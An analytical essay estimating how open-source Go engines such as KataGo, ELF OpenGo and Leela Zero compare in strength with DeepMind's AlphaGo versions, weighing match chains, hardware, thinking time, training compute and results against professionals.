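| KataGo network | Blocks | Rating | Lead over June 2019 |
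|---|---|---|---|
| Final network of June 2019 | 20 | 908 | – |
| Day 117 of the new run | 40 | 1,687 | 779 |
| Day 157, the end | 20 | 1,645 | 737 |
| Day 157, the end | 40 | 1,919 | 1,011 |

Comparing 20-block networks with each other gives 737 points, and using the strongest network gives 1,011. Until day 117, KataGo learned only from its own games, with some Go-specific inputs and training targets. In the last 40 days Wu also experimented with outside data, but he attributes the large late gains to a cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the network.

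The June 2019 network played in the same pool as the newer ones, so its rating, unlike Leela Zero's, doesn't depend on a chain of promotion matches. Most of the opponents came from KataGo's own runs. Wu chose a wide variety of them to avoid cycles, but still warned that the ratings may not carry over to other engines. From tests with different settings and hardware, he guessed that LZ272, a late 40-block Leela Zero network, would have "very roughly" 1,250 to 1,450 points on this scale. KataGo's strongest network would then lead it by 470 to 670 points at equal visits.

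### What supports "arguably comparable"

At equal playouts, the order of the public engines from weakest to strongest is fairly clear: ELF's prototype, ELF's final network, KataGo's June 2019 network (close to LZ200), LZ272, and KataGo's 2020 networks. Estimates that place these engines on DeepMind's scale usually rely on Tian and colleagues' judgement that ELF's final network is "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block models.

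The best support for it comes from how they trained the network. They used the same size as DeepMind, 20 blocks with 256 filters, and closely followed AlphaZero's published procedure. The amounts of training are also similar:

| | AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | about 21 million | about 20 million |
| Positions processed in training | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 3.1 billion |
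| Playouts per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Gate | 55% | none | none |

The number of training positions is the number of training steps multiplied by the positions in each step. Silver et al. (2018) give 700,000 steps for AlphaZero, and multiplying this by the 30 games per step that Tian and colleagues quote gives the number of games. Measured by either positions or games, ELF received about as much training as AlphaZero and more than the 20-block AlphaGo Zero. The ELF prototype also won all its games against professionals, which shows that it was superhuman but not by how much.

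The two DeepMind models were close in strength. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the 20-block AlphaGo Zero. That is a lead of 70 Elo points, but the error is also about 70, so the two could be almost equal. "Comparable to DeepMind's 20-block models" therefore describes a fairly narrow range of strength.

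An engine built from DeepMind's recipe may not match its strength, because DeepMind left some settings unpublished, and they can matter a lot. One is the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that stops several search threads from crowding into the same position. When Tian and colleagues set it to 0.1 instead of 1, ELF's prototype won only 22% of its games against the normal version, a deficit of 220 Elo points. This shows how much an unpublished setting could affect strength, though ELF itself used the best value they could find. They also had to guess the constant that balances exploration against known good moves, and they used AlphaGo Zero's search formula, while the final AlphaZero paper suggests a modified one.

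KataGo shows more directly that network size alone is a poor guide to strength. Its 20-block networks of June 2019 and June 2020 both have 256 channels, but they are 737 points apart at equal visits. Much of that gap comes from longer training and better methods. Even though ELF's run used the same procedure throughout, its networks varied considerably in strength from one to the next.

A gap of 1,000 points between ELF and DeepMind's 20-block models seems unlikely given how similar the training was. A gap of 200 points in either direction would not be surprising, given how such runs vary. Without a game against AlphaGo, the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

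Later papers that report beating AlphaZero don't necessarily fill the gap. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Go program trained with a new method, KLENT, won every game at 800 rollouts per move against an AlphaZero-style program that the researchers had trained themselves on the same limited budget. They trained that opponent with 16 rollouts per move, where DeepMind used 800. The paper includes Elo ratings only as supplementary information, because comparing them with other papers' ratings would require identical tournaments.

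### The tempting sum

KataGo's rating on AlphaGo Zero's scale can be estimated by assuming that ELF's final network is as strong as the 20-block AlphaGo Zero. A forum user read that version's rating from DeepMind's graphs as about 4,884 points. KataGo's June 2019 network, 69 points above ELF, would then have 4,884 + 69 = 4,953 points, and its June 2020 network would have about 5,653. The June 2020 estimate is 468 points above the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind rated at 5,185.

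| Step | Points | Basis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the 20-block AlphaGo Zero | 4,884 | Read off a graph | 0.4 or 1 second per move |
| ELF's final network equals it | 0 | Asserted, no games | None |
| KataGo of June 2019 above ELF | 69 ± 36 | 400 games | 1,600 playouts, one V100 |
| KataGo of June 2020 above June 2019 | over 700 | A pool mostly of KataGo networks | 1,200 visits |
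| Total | about 5,653 | | |

The total is less precise than it looks, because each step was measured differently and one wasn't measured at all. DeepMind used 0.4 seconds per move for the graph in the AlphaGo Zero paper and one second for the graph in the AlphaZero paper, but five seconds for the tournament that produced the 5,185 rating. Silver and colleagues equate 0.4 seconds with about 1,600 simulations, so five seconds would be about 20,000. The chain therefore adds gaps measured at 1,200 to 1,600 playouts to a base from fast games, then compares the total with a rating from much deeper searches. Wu's three matches suggest that the gap between KataGo and ELF is fairly stable when the search grows tenfold, but nobody has shown the same for the other steps.

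Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the 700-point step has an error of 50, combining it with the 36-point error on KataGo's lead over ELF gives about 62. If the assertion about ELF could also be wrong by 200 points, the total error is √(62² + 200²), or about 209. Another 10,000 games between KataGo and ELF would barely change this, since almost all of it comes from the assertion about ELF, the step without games. The estimator's choices also matter more than the sampling errors. With 96 points for KataGo's lead over ELF and 1,011 for its later progress, the steps add up to 5,991.

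It is more useful to calculate how wrong the assertion would have to be to change the conclusion. For KataGo's June 2020 network to be only as strong as the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, ELF would have to be 468 points weaker than the 20-block version, losing about 94% of games against it. That seems unlikely for a network of the same size with similar training. But the calculation also assumes that the 700 points hold against engines outside KataGo's family. If only half of them did, the margin would shrink to 118 points, and ELF would need to lose only 66% of those games. KataGo had probably passed the 40-block AlphaGo Zero at equal playouts by June 2020, but the chain of matches doesn't prove it.

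The claim that KataGo had passed AlphaGo Master in June 2019 holds up much less well under the same test. The chain puts KataGo 95 points above Master's 4,858, a lead that would disappear if ELF won 37% of its games against the 20-block AlphaGo Zero instead of half.

The chain reaches Leela Zero, as of spring 2018, through ELF's prototype. The prototype was 70 to 150 points below ELF's final network. The lower figure comes from the 60% score at the end of the new training run, and the higher one from Tian and colleagues' overall estimate. Leela Zero's network was 468 to 694 points below the prototype. That puts it 538 to 844 points below ELF's final network, or between about 4,040 and 4,350 on DeepMind's scale, well above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739.

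That ordering relies on DeepMind's large and poorly tested rating gap between AlphaGo Lee and the later versions. The only direct result is the 20-block AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, so the gap between those two is probably at least 600 points. If it were exactly 600, a Leela Zero network 538 points below the 20-block version would be slightly stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and one 844 points below would be clearly weaker. Match results therefore can't show that Leela Zero had passed AlphaGo Lee by April 2018 without relying on DeepMind's scale.

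### When A beats B and B beats C

All these sums assume transitivity, meaning that if engine A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that can be calculated from the other two. The calculated margin can be wrong even when the order is right. Wu wrote in KataGo's notes that he would not be surprised if two networks 400 points apart didn't produce quite the ten wins per loss that the Elo formula predicts.

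KataGo's notes may contain an example of this. They describe a 15-block network from the 2020 run as almost matching ELF's final network. The strongest 15-block network in their table has 935 points, 27 more than the 20-block network of June 2019, which beat ELF by 69. If the description refers to this 15-block network, it is 96 points above ELF according to the chain but slightly below ELF according to the description. The tests may have used different settings, but an inconsistency of about 100 points is a fair indication of what to expect when a chain links different families of engines.

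Even the order of engines can be wrong when they have different weaknesses. Leela Zero handled ladders better than ELF's prototype did, and some of its 18 wins came from ELF's ladder mistakes, though ELF was much stronger overall. A third engine that was generally weaker than Leela Zero but good at provoking ladders might have done better against ELF than Leela Zero did. Nobody knows which weaknesses AlphaGo's final versions had, or whether KataGo would have been good at finding them.

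Ratings linked through a chain of matches can be off by hundreds of points when the gaps in strength are large, and a single estimate doesn't reveal the error. An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates AlphaZero's strength on goratings.org, a rating list for human professionals. It starts from a result that puts AlphaZero, at 800 simulations per move, 1,868 points above Pachi, and then connects Pachi to human players "assuming transitivity". Three versions of the calculation gave AlphaZero 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174 points. The top professional on the list had 3,845 at the time, so AlphaZero comes out anywhere from nearly level with the best human to more than 600 points behind. Because of this discrepancy, the appendix also looks for a link through the earlier AlphaGo versions that had played against humans.

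The main subject of that paper is a more serious problem for match chains. It describes programs that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and did so, although KataGo is superhuman against ordinary opponents. Such a program only needs to steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, so it can win without being a good Go player in general.

Wu had warned about such positions in 2019 on Jane Street's blog. He wrote that Go engines were "still superhuman on average" but weak in fights that stretch across the board and in certain unusual shapes. His example was problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, which is perhaps the hardest Go problem ever composed. Almost every engine failed to analyze it correctly, including KataGo, which was by then about as strong as ELF. Wu then trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics cards, with about 70% of its self-play games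 starting from positions in the problem. After that, KataGo could analyze most of the problem correctly, and it suggested new moves in the main line. Ordinary matches had not revealed the weakness because such positions hardly ever come up in them.

An Elo rating has the same limitation because it is an average over the opponents in the pool. If a tester added one of the adversarial programs to Wu's pool, KataGo's rating would fall by an amount that depended on how many games the two played, even though the network had not changed. DeepMind's tournament had AlphaGo versions and a few older programs, and KataGo's had mostly KataGo networks, so even a correct chain between the two would show only how the engines compare on average against fairly similar opponents. It would not predict the score of a match between KataGo and AlphaGo if either had a weakness that the other could exploit.

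## Adjusting for hardware and thinking time

The score of a match between KataGo and AlphaGo would also depend on each program's hardware and thinking time, so a ranking has to specify them for both sides. A program that searches more positions plays better, and the machines behind these programs differ in speed by a factor of ten or more. In *Bot strength*, on the forum Life in 19x19, wineandgolover asked whether anyone had a convincing way to rank the AlphaGo versions alongside KataGo. gennan answered that KataGo may have passed AlphaGo if both make millions of playouts per move, but that this may not hold for KataGo making 1,000 on a mediocre laptop.

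Thinking time alone can change which of two engines is stronger. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches with a learned model of the game, while AlphaZero uses the actual rules. In the thread *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a user read DeepMind's graphs as showing MuZero ahead of AlphaZero at 0.1 to 20 seconds per move and behind it at 20 to 50 seconds. lightvector explained there that MuZero's model of the board gets less accurate with each move it looks ahead, which hurts deep searches most.

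### What each condition favours

Comparing engines at equal playouts favours larger networks because it doesn't account for the extra computation they need per evaluation. Wu models this computation as the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so a 40-block network needs twice as much as a 20-block one with the same number of channels. He warns that his ratings, which gave every engine 1,600 visits, unfairly favour Leela Zero's 40-block network over ELF's 20-block one.

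Mike Novack, another user in wineandgolover's thread, raised a different objection. An engine's gains may level off beyond some number of playouts, and a tester may pick a number past that point for one engine but not for the other. He preferred equal time, about a minute per move, because people play Go against a clock.

Equal thinking time favours the engine with more powerful hardware. wineandgolover replied that AlphaGo Lee's many chips had made up for its weaker play, and that equal time is easier to defend when the hardware is also equivalent.

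Equal hardware favours small networks and well-tuned software. In the thread where lightvector announced a new KataGo run, the user And reported two games on a GT 610, a very slow graphics card, at 120 seconds per move. KataGo used a 10-block network with 128 channels, which by Wu's formula needs an eighth of the computation per evaluation that ELF's does. Each engine won one game. Two games are weak evidence, but such a small network would probably have had much less chance at equal playouts.

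The result at equal hardware also depends on which machine the tester chooses. Modern graphics cards can calculate with 16-bit numbers, which is faster than using the usual 32 bits. KataGo's slower version didn't support 16-bit numbers at the time, so lightvector expected ELF to beat it. He assumed ELF's network was running in Leela Zero's program, which could benefit from 16-bit numbers even on somewhat older cards.

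Nobody outside Google can run AlphaGo on a graphics card, so anyone comparing it with an open engine has to estimate the effect of the hardware difference. They take the ratio of the two programs' playouts per second, express it as a number of doublings, and multiply by the Elo gain per doubling.

### What each program ran on

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes an early AlphaGo that ran 40 search threads on 48 CPU cores and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and a distributed version that used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Silver and colleagues also give 176 GPUs for AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Lee used 48 Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while Master and Zero used four each. DeepMind could have spread Zero over many machines, as it did Lee, but chose the simplest search.

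A TPU is a chip that Google designed to run trained neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first generation, which Google installed in its data centres from 2015. Evaluating a network consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding up the products. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 units that do this at the same time, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. It works with 8-bit numbers, which are usually precise enough for a trained network and take much less work to multiply than the more precise numbers that GPUs use. In tests on six of Google's networks, including AlphaGo's, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the K80, a GPU of the same period. The test servers held four TPUs, the same number as AlphaGo Zero's machine.

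| Program | Playing hardware | Playouts per second |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | not published |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | not published |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | about 16,700 in the teaching tool, chips not stated |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 4 TPUs | about 4,000 in self-play, chips not stated |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores | about 16,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | one V100 | 1,600 to 2,100 |
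| KataGo, 2019 | one V100 | not published |
| KataGo, 2020, 40 blocks of 384 channels | two RTX 2080 Ti | about 1,700 |

Leela Zero has no row because it ran on whatever hardware its users owned. The AlphaZero speed comes from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. ELF's lower figure is from its games against professionals, when it made about 80,000 rollouts in 50 seconds. The higher figure is from Wu's matches, where ELF made 16,000 playouts in 7.5 seconds with larger batches.

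Two published comparisons of TPUs with graphics cards disagree widely. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero* that a first-generation TPU is "roughly similar" to an Nvidia Titan V in inference speed, the speed of running a trained network. The chess site ChessBase called the Titan V nearly identical in performance to the RTX 2080 Ti, which cost $1,200 at the time. By these comparisons, DeepMind's match machine would be about as fast as four consumer cards costing $4,800 in total. Tian and colleagues say in a footnote that one TPU has nearly the throughput of eight V100s.

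The footnote refers to a December 2018 benchmark for training an image-recognition network. Google designed the first-generation TPU for inference and bought GPUs for training, so the benchmark must have used a later chip. DeepMind's comparison is the relevant one here because it covers the chips AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played on, and their use for inference during a match.

### What a doubling is worth

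Tian and colleagues measured the value of extra search by playing ELF's final network against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts, at counts from 800 to 25,600. White won 80 to 90% of the games when it had the doubled search, a gain of about 250 to 400 Elo points. Black won only 55 to 75% with the same advantage, a gain of about 35 to 200 points, and its win rate fell to nearly 50% as the counts rose. They attribute Black's smaller gain to komi, which Black may struggle to make up at that level however deeply it searches.

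The paper puts the gain at about 200 points per doubling of rollouts. Using the same network on both sides could bias the test, because the player with more rollouts sees every branch its opponent explores. A second test, in which the prototype played the final network, also gave about 200 points per doubling.

The average hides a decline toward the top of the tested range, where White wins 80 to 90% of games and Black wins 50%. If the players alternate colours, that comes to 65 to 70% overall, or only about 110 to 150 points.

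DeepMind's own ratings give a similar number. The 40-block AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points when it searched for five seconds instead of playing its most probable move. Five seconds is 20,000 playouts at the self-play speed in the table and 80,000 at AlphaZero's match speed. That is 14 to 16 doublings from a single evaluation, so each doubling is worth 130 to 150 points on average. This is consistent with lightvector's remark that a factor of two is worth "easily more than 100". The conversions below use 100 and 200 points per doubling as the low and high values, and the true figure for long searches is probably in the lower half of that range.

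### AlphaGo Zero's speed and ELF's

Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 per second. ELF on one V100 ran 80,000 rollouts in 50 seconds, or 1,600 per second. AlphaGo Zero was therefore 2.5 times as fast, which is 1.32 doublings (log₂ 2.5). At 100 to 200 Elo points per doubling, ELF on one V100 would trail AlphaGo Zero by 132 to 264 points with the same time per move if the two networks were equally good.

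The least certain assumption in this calculation is the hardware behind the 0.4 seconds. That figure is for self-play, and the paper doesn't say how many TPUs each search used. AlphaZero searched 16,000 positions per second on four TPUs, or 4,000 per TPU, which matches AlphaGo Zero's self-play speed. AlphaGo Zero's self-play searches therefore probably ran on one TPU each, and the match machine would have been four times faster. The ratio to ELF would then be 10 instead of 2.5, which is 3.32 doublings, or 332 to 664 points.

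DeepMind's rating tournament allowed five seconds per move. On four TPUs, that would have been enough for about 80,000 simulations with a 20-block network, and perhaps 40,000 with the 40-block one if it ran at half the speed.

The conversion also treats a playout as equally useful in both programs, although playouts run in parallel are less useful. AlphaGo Zero sent positions to the network in groups of eight, and keeping four TPUs busy would have required many playouts at once. This would make AlphaGo's real advantage smaller than the calculated one.

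The adjustment also assumes that a doubling is worth the same outside the range that Tian and colleagues tested. ELF's 50-second searches were three times longer than the longest in their experiment, and AlphaGo Zero would have run 800,000 simulations in that time on four TPUs. The lower values, 132 and 332 points, are safer for games at such speeds.

### AlphaGo Master's teaching tool and KataGo

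The second conversion starts from an opening library that DeepMind published in December 2017. In *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, pookpooi relayed an announcement by Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, that AlphaGo Master had used nearly 10 minutes and 10 million simulations for each evaluation. That is about 1 million playouts per minute. SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes the same number of simulations from DeepMind's site.

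In wineandgolover's thread, gennan compared this with a user's August 2020 report that KataGo made roughly 100,000 playouts per minute on two RTX 2080 Ti cards. The ratio is again 10, so the conversion gives the same 332 to 664 points in AlphaGo's favour.

gennan didn't know what hardware had produced the library and guessed at four TPUs. The speeds support the guess, since 10 million simulations in 10 minutes is 16,700 per second, within 5% of AlphaZero's speed on four TPUs. The library covers 370,000 positions, which would have taken one machine about seven years at 10 minutes each, so DeepMind must have used many machines side by side. That doesn't reveal how many chips worked on each position.

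The factor of 10 overstates the difference between the machines, because most of it came from KataGo's larger network. KataGo was using a network of 40 blocks and 384 channels, which by Wu's formula takes 4.5 times as much computation per evaluation as one of 20 blocks and 256 channels. With the smaller network, the same two cards would have made about 450,000 playouts per minute, or 7,500 per second. That is a little under half the speed of AlphaZero's four TPUs, as one would expect if a TPU is about as fast as an RTX 2080 Ti.

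Subtracting the 332 to 664 points from KataGo's strength makes sense only if the calculation also credits KataGo with the large network's accuracy. Otherwise it counts the extra computation the network needs but not the accuracy gained. The calculation has a similar gap for Master, because Silver and colleagues say that it had the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero but don't say whether that means 20 or 40 blocks.

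ELF's software also seems to have used its hardware less efficiently than KataGo's did. ELF made at most 2,100 playouts per second on a V100, while the KataGo report implies about 3,750 on each consumer card with a network of the same size. This comparison relies on one user's figure and a rough formula for compute, but the lower efficiency may explain why ELF's speed fell so far short of a TPU's.

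### From a server to a laptop

The chain of matches put KataGo's 20-block network of June 2020 about 468 points above the 40-block AlphaGo Zero at equal playouts. That lead makes up for a search 5 times smaller than AlphaGo Zero's if each doubling of playouts adds 200 points, or 25 times smaller if it adds 100. Whether KataGo matches AlphaGo Zero therefore depends on the computer it runs on.

Suppose both programs have five seconds per move and AlphaGo Zero makes 40,000 playouts on its four TPUs. KataGo's 20-block network is the same size as ELF's, so assume it runs at about 1,800 playouts per second on a V100, the speed ELF reached in Wu's 9-second match. Assume also that four V100s are four times as fast as one, and that a laptop makes 1,000 playouts per move, gennan's figure.

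| KataGo's machine | Playouts in 5 seconds | KataGo's lead at 100 points per doubling | KataGo's lead at 200 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with four V100s | about 35,600 | +451 | +434 |
| One V100 | about 8,900 | +251 | +34 |
| Laptop | 1,000 | −64 | −596 |

The same network is clearly ahead on the server and somewhere between slightly and very far behind on the laptop. On a single V100, whether it is ahead depends almost entirely on how many points a doubling is worth. The 468-point figure could easily be wrong by 200, which is enough to erase the lead on one V100 but not on the server.

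The same arithmetic applies to AlphaGo Lee, which ran on 48 TPUs. On the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used, it would have had a twelfth of the computing power, or 3.6 fewer doublings. That would lower its rating on DeepMind's scale by about 360 to 720 points, from 3,739 to between about 3,020 and 3,380. The real drop may be smaller, since a search spread over many machines wastes some computation. An open engine could therefore beat AlphaGo Lee's program on equal hardware well before it could beat the 48-TPU system that played in Seoul.

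### Training cost

The computing power used to train a network is separate from the computing power it uses to play, and is usually far larger. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 TPU-years, ELF's about 74 GPU-years, and KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo's run lasted 19 days and used at most 28 GPUs at once.

The figure for AlphaZero may be too low. It equals the run's 5,000 self-play TPUs working for three days, but DeepMind's December 2018 announcement gives 13 days for Go. If all 5,000 worked throughout, the total would be about 178 TPU-years. The run's target was also weaker than the strongest AlphaGo. The preprint compares AlphaZero with the 20-block AlphaGo Zero and notes that DeepMind ultimately trained Master and Zero for about 100 times the eight hours AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee.

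Nobody has published how much computation AlphaGo Zero's training used, because Silver and colleagues don't say how many machines generated its games. At about 150 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, its 4.9 million games would take roughly 9 years of continuous searching. Finishing them in three days would require more than 1,100 searches running in parallel. The 40-block version's 29 million games would take about 55 years, or 110 if the larger network took twice as long per move. If each search used one TPU, these totals are in TPU-years.

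Wu also measured how much each of six techniques contributed to KataGo's reduction in training by removing one at a time in two-day runs. Without one of them, the program needed 1.25 to 1.65 times as much training to reach the same rating. The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of the fiftyfold reduction relative to ELF. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

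The computation needed for training affects when an open engine could match AlphaGo, because it limits who can try. Reproducing the method at 74 GPU-years took a company like Facebook or years of volunteers' spare computing time. A single developer with access to 27 graphics cards could complete a 1.4 GPU-year run in under three weeks. A team that had known Wu's techniques in October 2017 could in principle have trained a network of ELF's strength by the end of that year.

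The training compute figures don't affect whether a given network matched AlphaGo. ELF's final network plays the same moves whether its training took 74 GPU-years or 1.4, and a match would test only the network, the search program, the hardware and the thinking time. Measuring the lag requires dating the release of an actual network and judging its strength under stated conditions. The compute figures can then help explain why the network appeared when it did.

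## Using human opponents, server ratings and handicaps

Professionals are the only strong opponents that both AlphaGo and the open engines have faced. Games against them let us judge an engine's strength without linking engines through a chain of matches, and DeepMind used a few human results to anchor the lower part of its scale. But from 2017 onwards the best engines hardly ever lost an even game to a human, and we can't tell from a run of wins how much stronger the winner was.

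### Results against professionals

AlphaGo Lee won its match 4–1 in even games, with two hours of thinking time per player. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Master anonymously around the new year of 2017, first on the Korean server Tygem and then on the Chinese server Fox. It played as Magister and Master, and nearly all of its 60 games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds per move. It later beat Ke Jie 3–0 with much longer time limits.

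ELF OpenGo's prototype played under conditions more favorable to the humans. Tian and colleagues arranged five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. ELF had 50 seconds per move on one V100 and could not think during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit. Most games took three to four hours, and one took more than six. The players received a fee and a significant bonus for any win, but ELF won all 20 games. Facebook (2018) had announced a score of 14–0 when it released the engine. Those games are presumably part of the 20, so adding the two scores would count them twice.

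The evidence for Leela Zero is more limited. *How strong is Leela Zero* (Uberdude, 2019) describes one game on Fox in which Uberdude played the moves of network no. 191 against an account that he believed belonged to Li Jianyu, a Chinese professional. Leela Zero won easily, running on a GeForce 1060, a mid-range graphics card, with a few thousand playouts per move. Li was ranked 441st in the world on goratings.org with a rating of 3,079, while the very top professionals were above 3,600.

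### The least that a winning streak can show

Suppose an engine has the same chance *p* of winning each game, and the games are independent. It wins all *n* games with probability *p^n*. If *p* is so low that *p^n* is under 5%, a clean score would have been a surprise, so the usual 95% lower bound is the value at which *p^n* equals 0.05:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ELF's 20 games, this gives 0.861, or a lead of at least about 317 Elo points over its opponents. For Master's 60 games, it gives 0.951, or about 516 points. The same reasoning extends to scores that include a loss:

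| Engine | Opponents | Score | Thinking time | Lower bound on the engine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | two hours per player | −113 |
| AlphaGo Master | top professionals online | 60–0 | mostly 20 or 30 seconds per move | 516 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | long | −94 |
| ELF prototype | four of the top 30 | 20–0 | 50 seconds per move for ELF, no limit for humans | 317 |
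| Leela Zero no. 191 | one professional | 1–0 | probably 20 or 30 seconds per move | −511 |

The negative numbers mean that the score alone doesn't rule out the engine being slightly, or even much, weaker than its opponent. A player rated 94 points below Ke Jie would win three straight games against him one time in 20.

The bounds for ELF and Master differ by 199 points only because Master played 40 more games. When ELF's record grew from 14–0 to 20–0, its bound rose from 249 to 317, though the network hadn't changed. Both records also fit the same true lead. An engine 700 points ahead of its opponents wins 98.3% of its games, so it would sweep 20 games about 70% of the time and 60 games about 35% of the time. The records also allow for ELF being stronger than Master or much weaker. To show a lead of 1,000 points, an engine would need about 950 wins in a row, which is more games than any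 professional is likely to play.

A loss is more informative than a win because it puts an upper limit on the engine's strength. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 score is hard to reconcile with a lead of more than about 795 points over Lee Sedol, because an engine further ahead would rarely lose even one game in five. Lee's win in the fourth game is the only result in the table that sets such a limit for any AlphaGo version.

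The assumption that the games are independent is also doubtful, because a professional who plays five games against the same engine can learn its habits and try the same trick again. ELF's estimates suggest that some games were closer than the score implies. In the eight games that Tian and colleagues plotted, ELF's estimated chance of winning sometimes fell suddenly, which they attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those points but could not hold it to the end.

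### Ratings on Go servers

Go servers rate each account by its wins and losses, so a server rating could measure an engine's strength more precisely than an unbeaten record. To compare AlphaGo with an open engine this way, both would need ratings on the same server from games against similar opponents.

Fox comes closest because Master and several open engines played there. One of those engines was PhoenixGo, which TechNode (2018) described as playing at a professional level on a single graphics card. A team at Tencent's messaging service WeChat built it on AlphaGo Zero's method and released its code and network in May 2018. It started playing on Fox at the end of January under the name BensonDarr, according to WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. *PhoenixGo* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists a second Fox account, 金毛测试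 ("golden retriever test").

In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude (2018) reported that his Fox account, which played Leela Zero's moves, had reached 9 dan, where he found it much harder to win. A 9-dan rank is a poor guide to an engine's strength, because players of very different levels hold it. Some opponents may also have been using engines. In the same thread, he reviewed a game against a Chinese 5 dan who, with about 20 seconds per move, repeatedly played the moves that Leela Zero and ELF preferred. If that player was using an engine, the game is better evidence of how Leela Zero fared against other engines than against people.

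Tygem, where Master began its run, also operated KataGo for its 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo. That was an exhibition match with a handicap, so it doesn't provide a server rating to compare with Master's.

KGS and OGS are servers where mostly amateurs play, and AlphaGo has no known account on either. In chut's thread about Leela Zero's scale, the user moha suggested searching old posts for Leela Zero's matches against humans on the two servers. But an engine's strength can change suddenly if its owner installs a new network, and its rank takes a while to catch up. Ranks on the two servers also differ, even for a human whose strength is stable. Uberdude, for example, lists himself as 4 dan in Britain, 4 dan on KGS and 7 dan on OGS.

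Ratings on the bot-only Computer Go Server (CGOS), where PhoenixGo played as cronus, have no direct connection to human strength. Leela Zero reached the top of the server's list for the small 9-by-9 board in April 2018, according to the mailing-list thread *Leela Zero on 9x9* (2018). One volunteer had trained that network in three months on one graphics card, with 3.2 million self-play games. Its 9-by-9 rating doesn't measure play on the full board, and Kyle Biedermann cautioned in the thread that the absence of Zen, a strong commercial program, might have affected the rating.

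The rules behind a CGOS rating can be hard to find, which is partly why xela calculated *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*. The rules have also changed. Yamashita released a version in 2021 that used a komi of 7 and counted draws, while the engine matches described so far used a komi of 7.5, which makes draws impossible. AlphaGo also has no known CGOS account.

An engine can join the professional list at goratings.org only through games against human opponents, which brings back the problem of lower bounds. If ELF's four opponents had averaged 3,500 points, the prototype would have rated at least 3,817, with no upper limit.

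A rating point doesn't even represent the same skill at different levels of one scale. gennan, in *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, gave the formula that the European Go Federation planned to use to turn its ratings into win rates. If two players have ratings *G₁* and *G₂*, the odds that the first one wins are

$$\left(\frac{3300-G_2}{3300-G_1}\right)^7$$

A player rated 2,100 has odds of 1.75 to 1 against one rated 2,000, which is a 64% win rate and a difference of 97 Elo points. For a player rated 2,800 against one rated 2,700, the odds are 3.58 to 1, the win rate is 78%, and the difference is 222 Elo points. The odds become infinite at 3,300, so the formula cannot rate an engine above that level. A converted rating would depend mostly on how the formula behaves near this limit, where there are no human players to test it.

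### Handicaps as a yardstick

If an engine wins every even game against a human, the results don't show how much stronger it is. Handicap stones can measure the gap. The human takes one stone, then two, then three, until each side wins about half the games, and the number of stones needed is the measure.

A two-stone handicap is worth less than two full moves. Black places two stones before White's first move, which puts Black one move ahead of the usual start, and White's komi also drops to half a point. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, estimated the total advantage for the 2026 match at about one and a half moves, or 18 to 18.5 points, in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*.

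Before 2026, the evidence on handicaps came mostly from casual games. Morse said that FineArt, a closed engine from Tencent, won about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals on Fox at one minute per move, and perhaps slightly less against the best. That win rate means FineArt was still about 380 Elo points ahead after giving the handicap. KataGo had also dominated professionals at two stones and often won when giving three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

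Handicap sizes aren't a reliable way to rank engines. In *Another Go AI Opensourced* (May 2018), Uberdude recalled thinking FineArt was slightly stronger than PhoenixGo, partly because FineArt was giving professionals bigger handicaps. He became less sure after PhoenixGo won an international tournament for Go programs.

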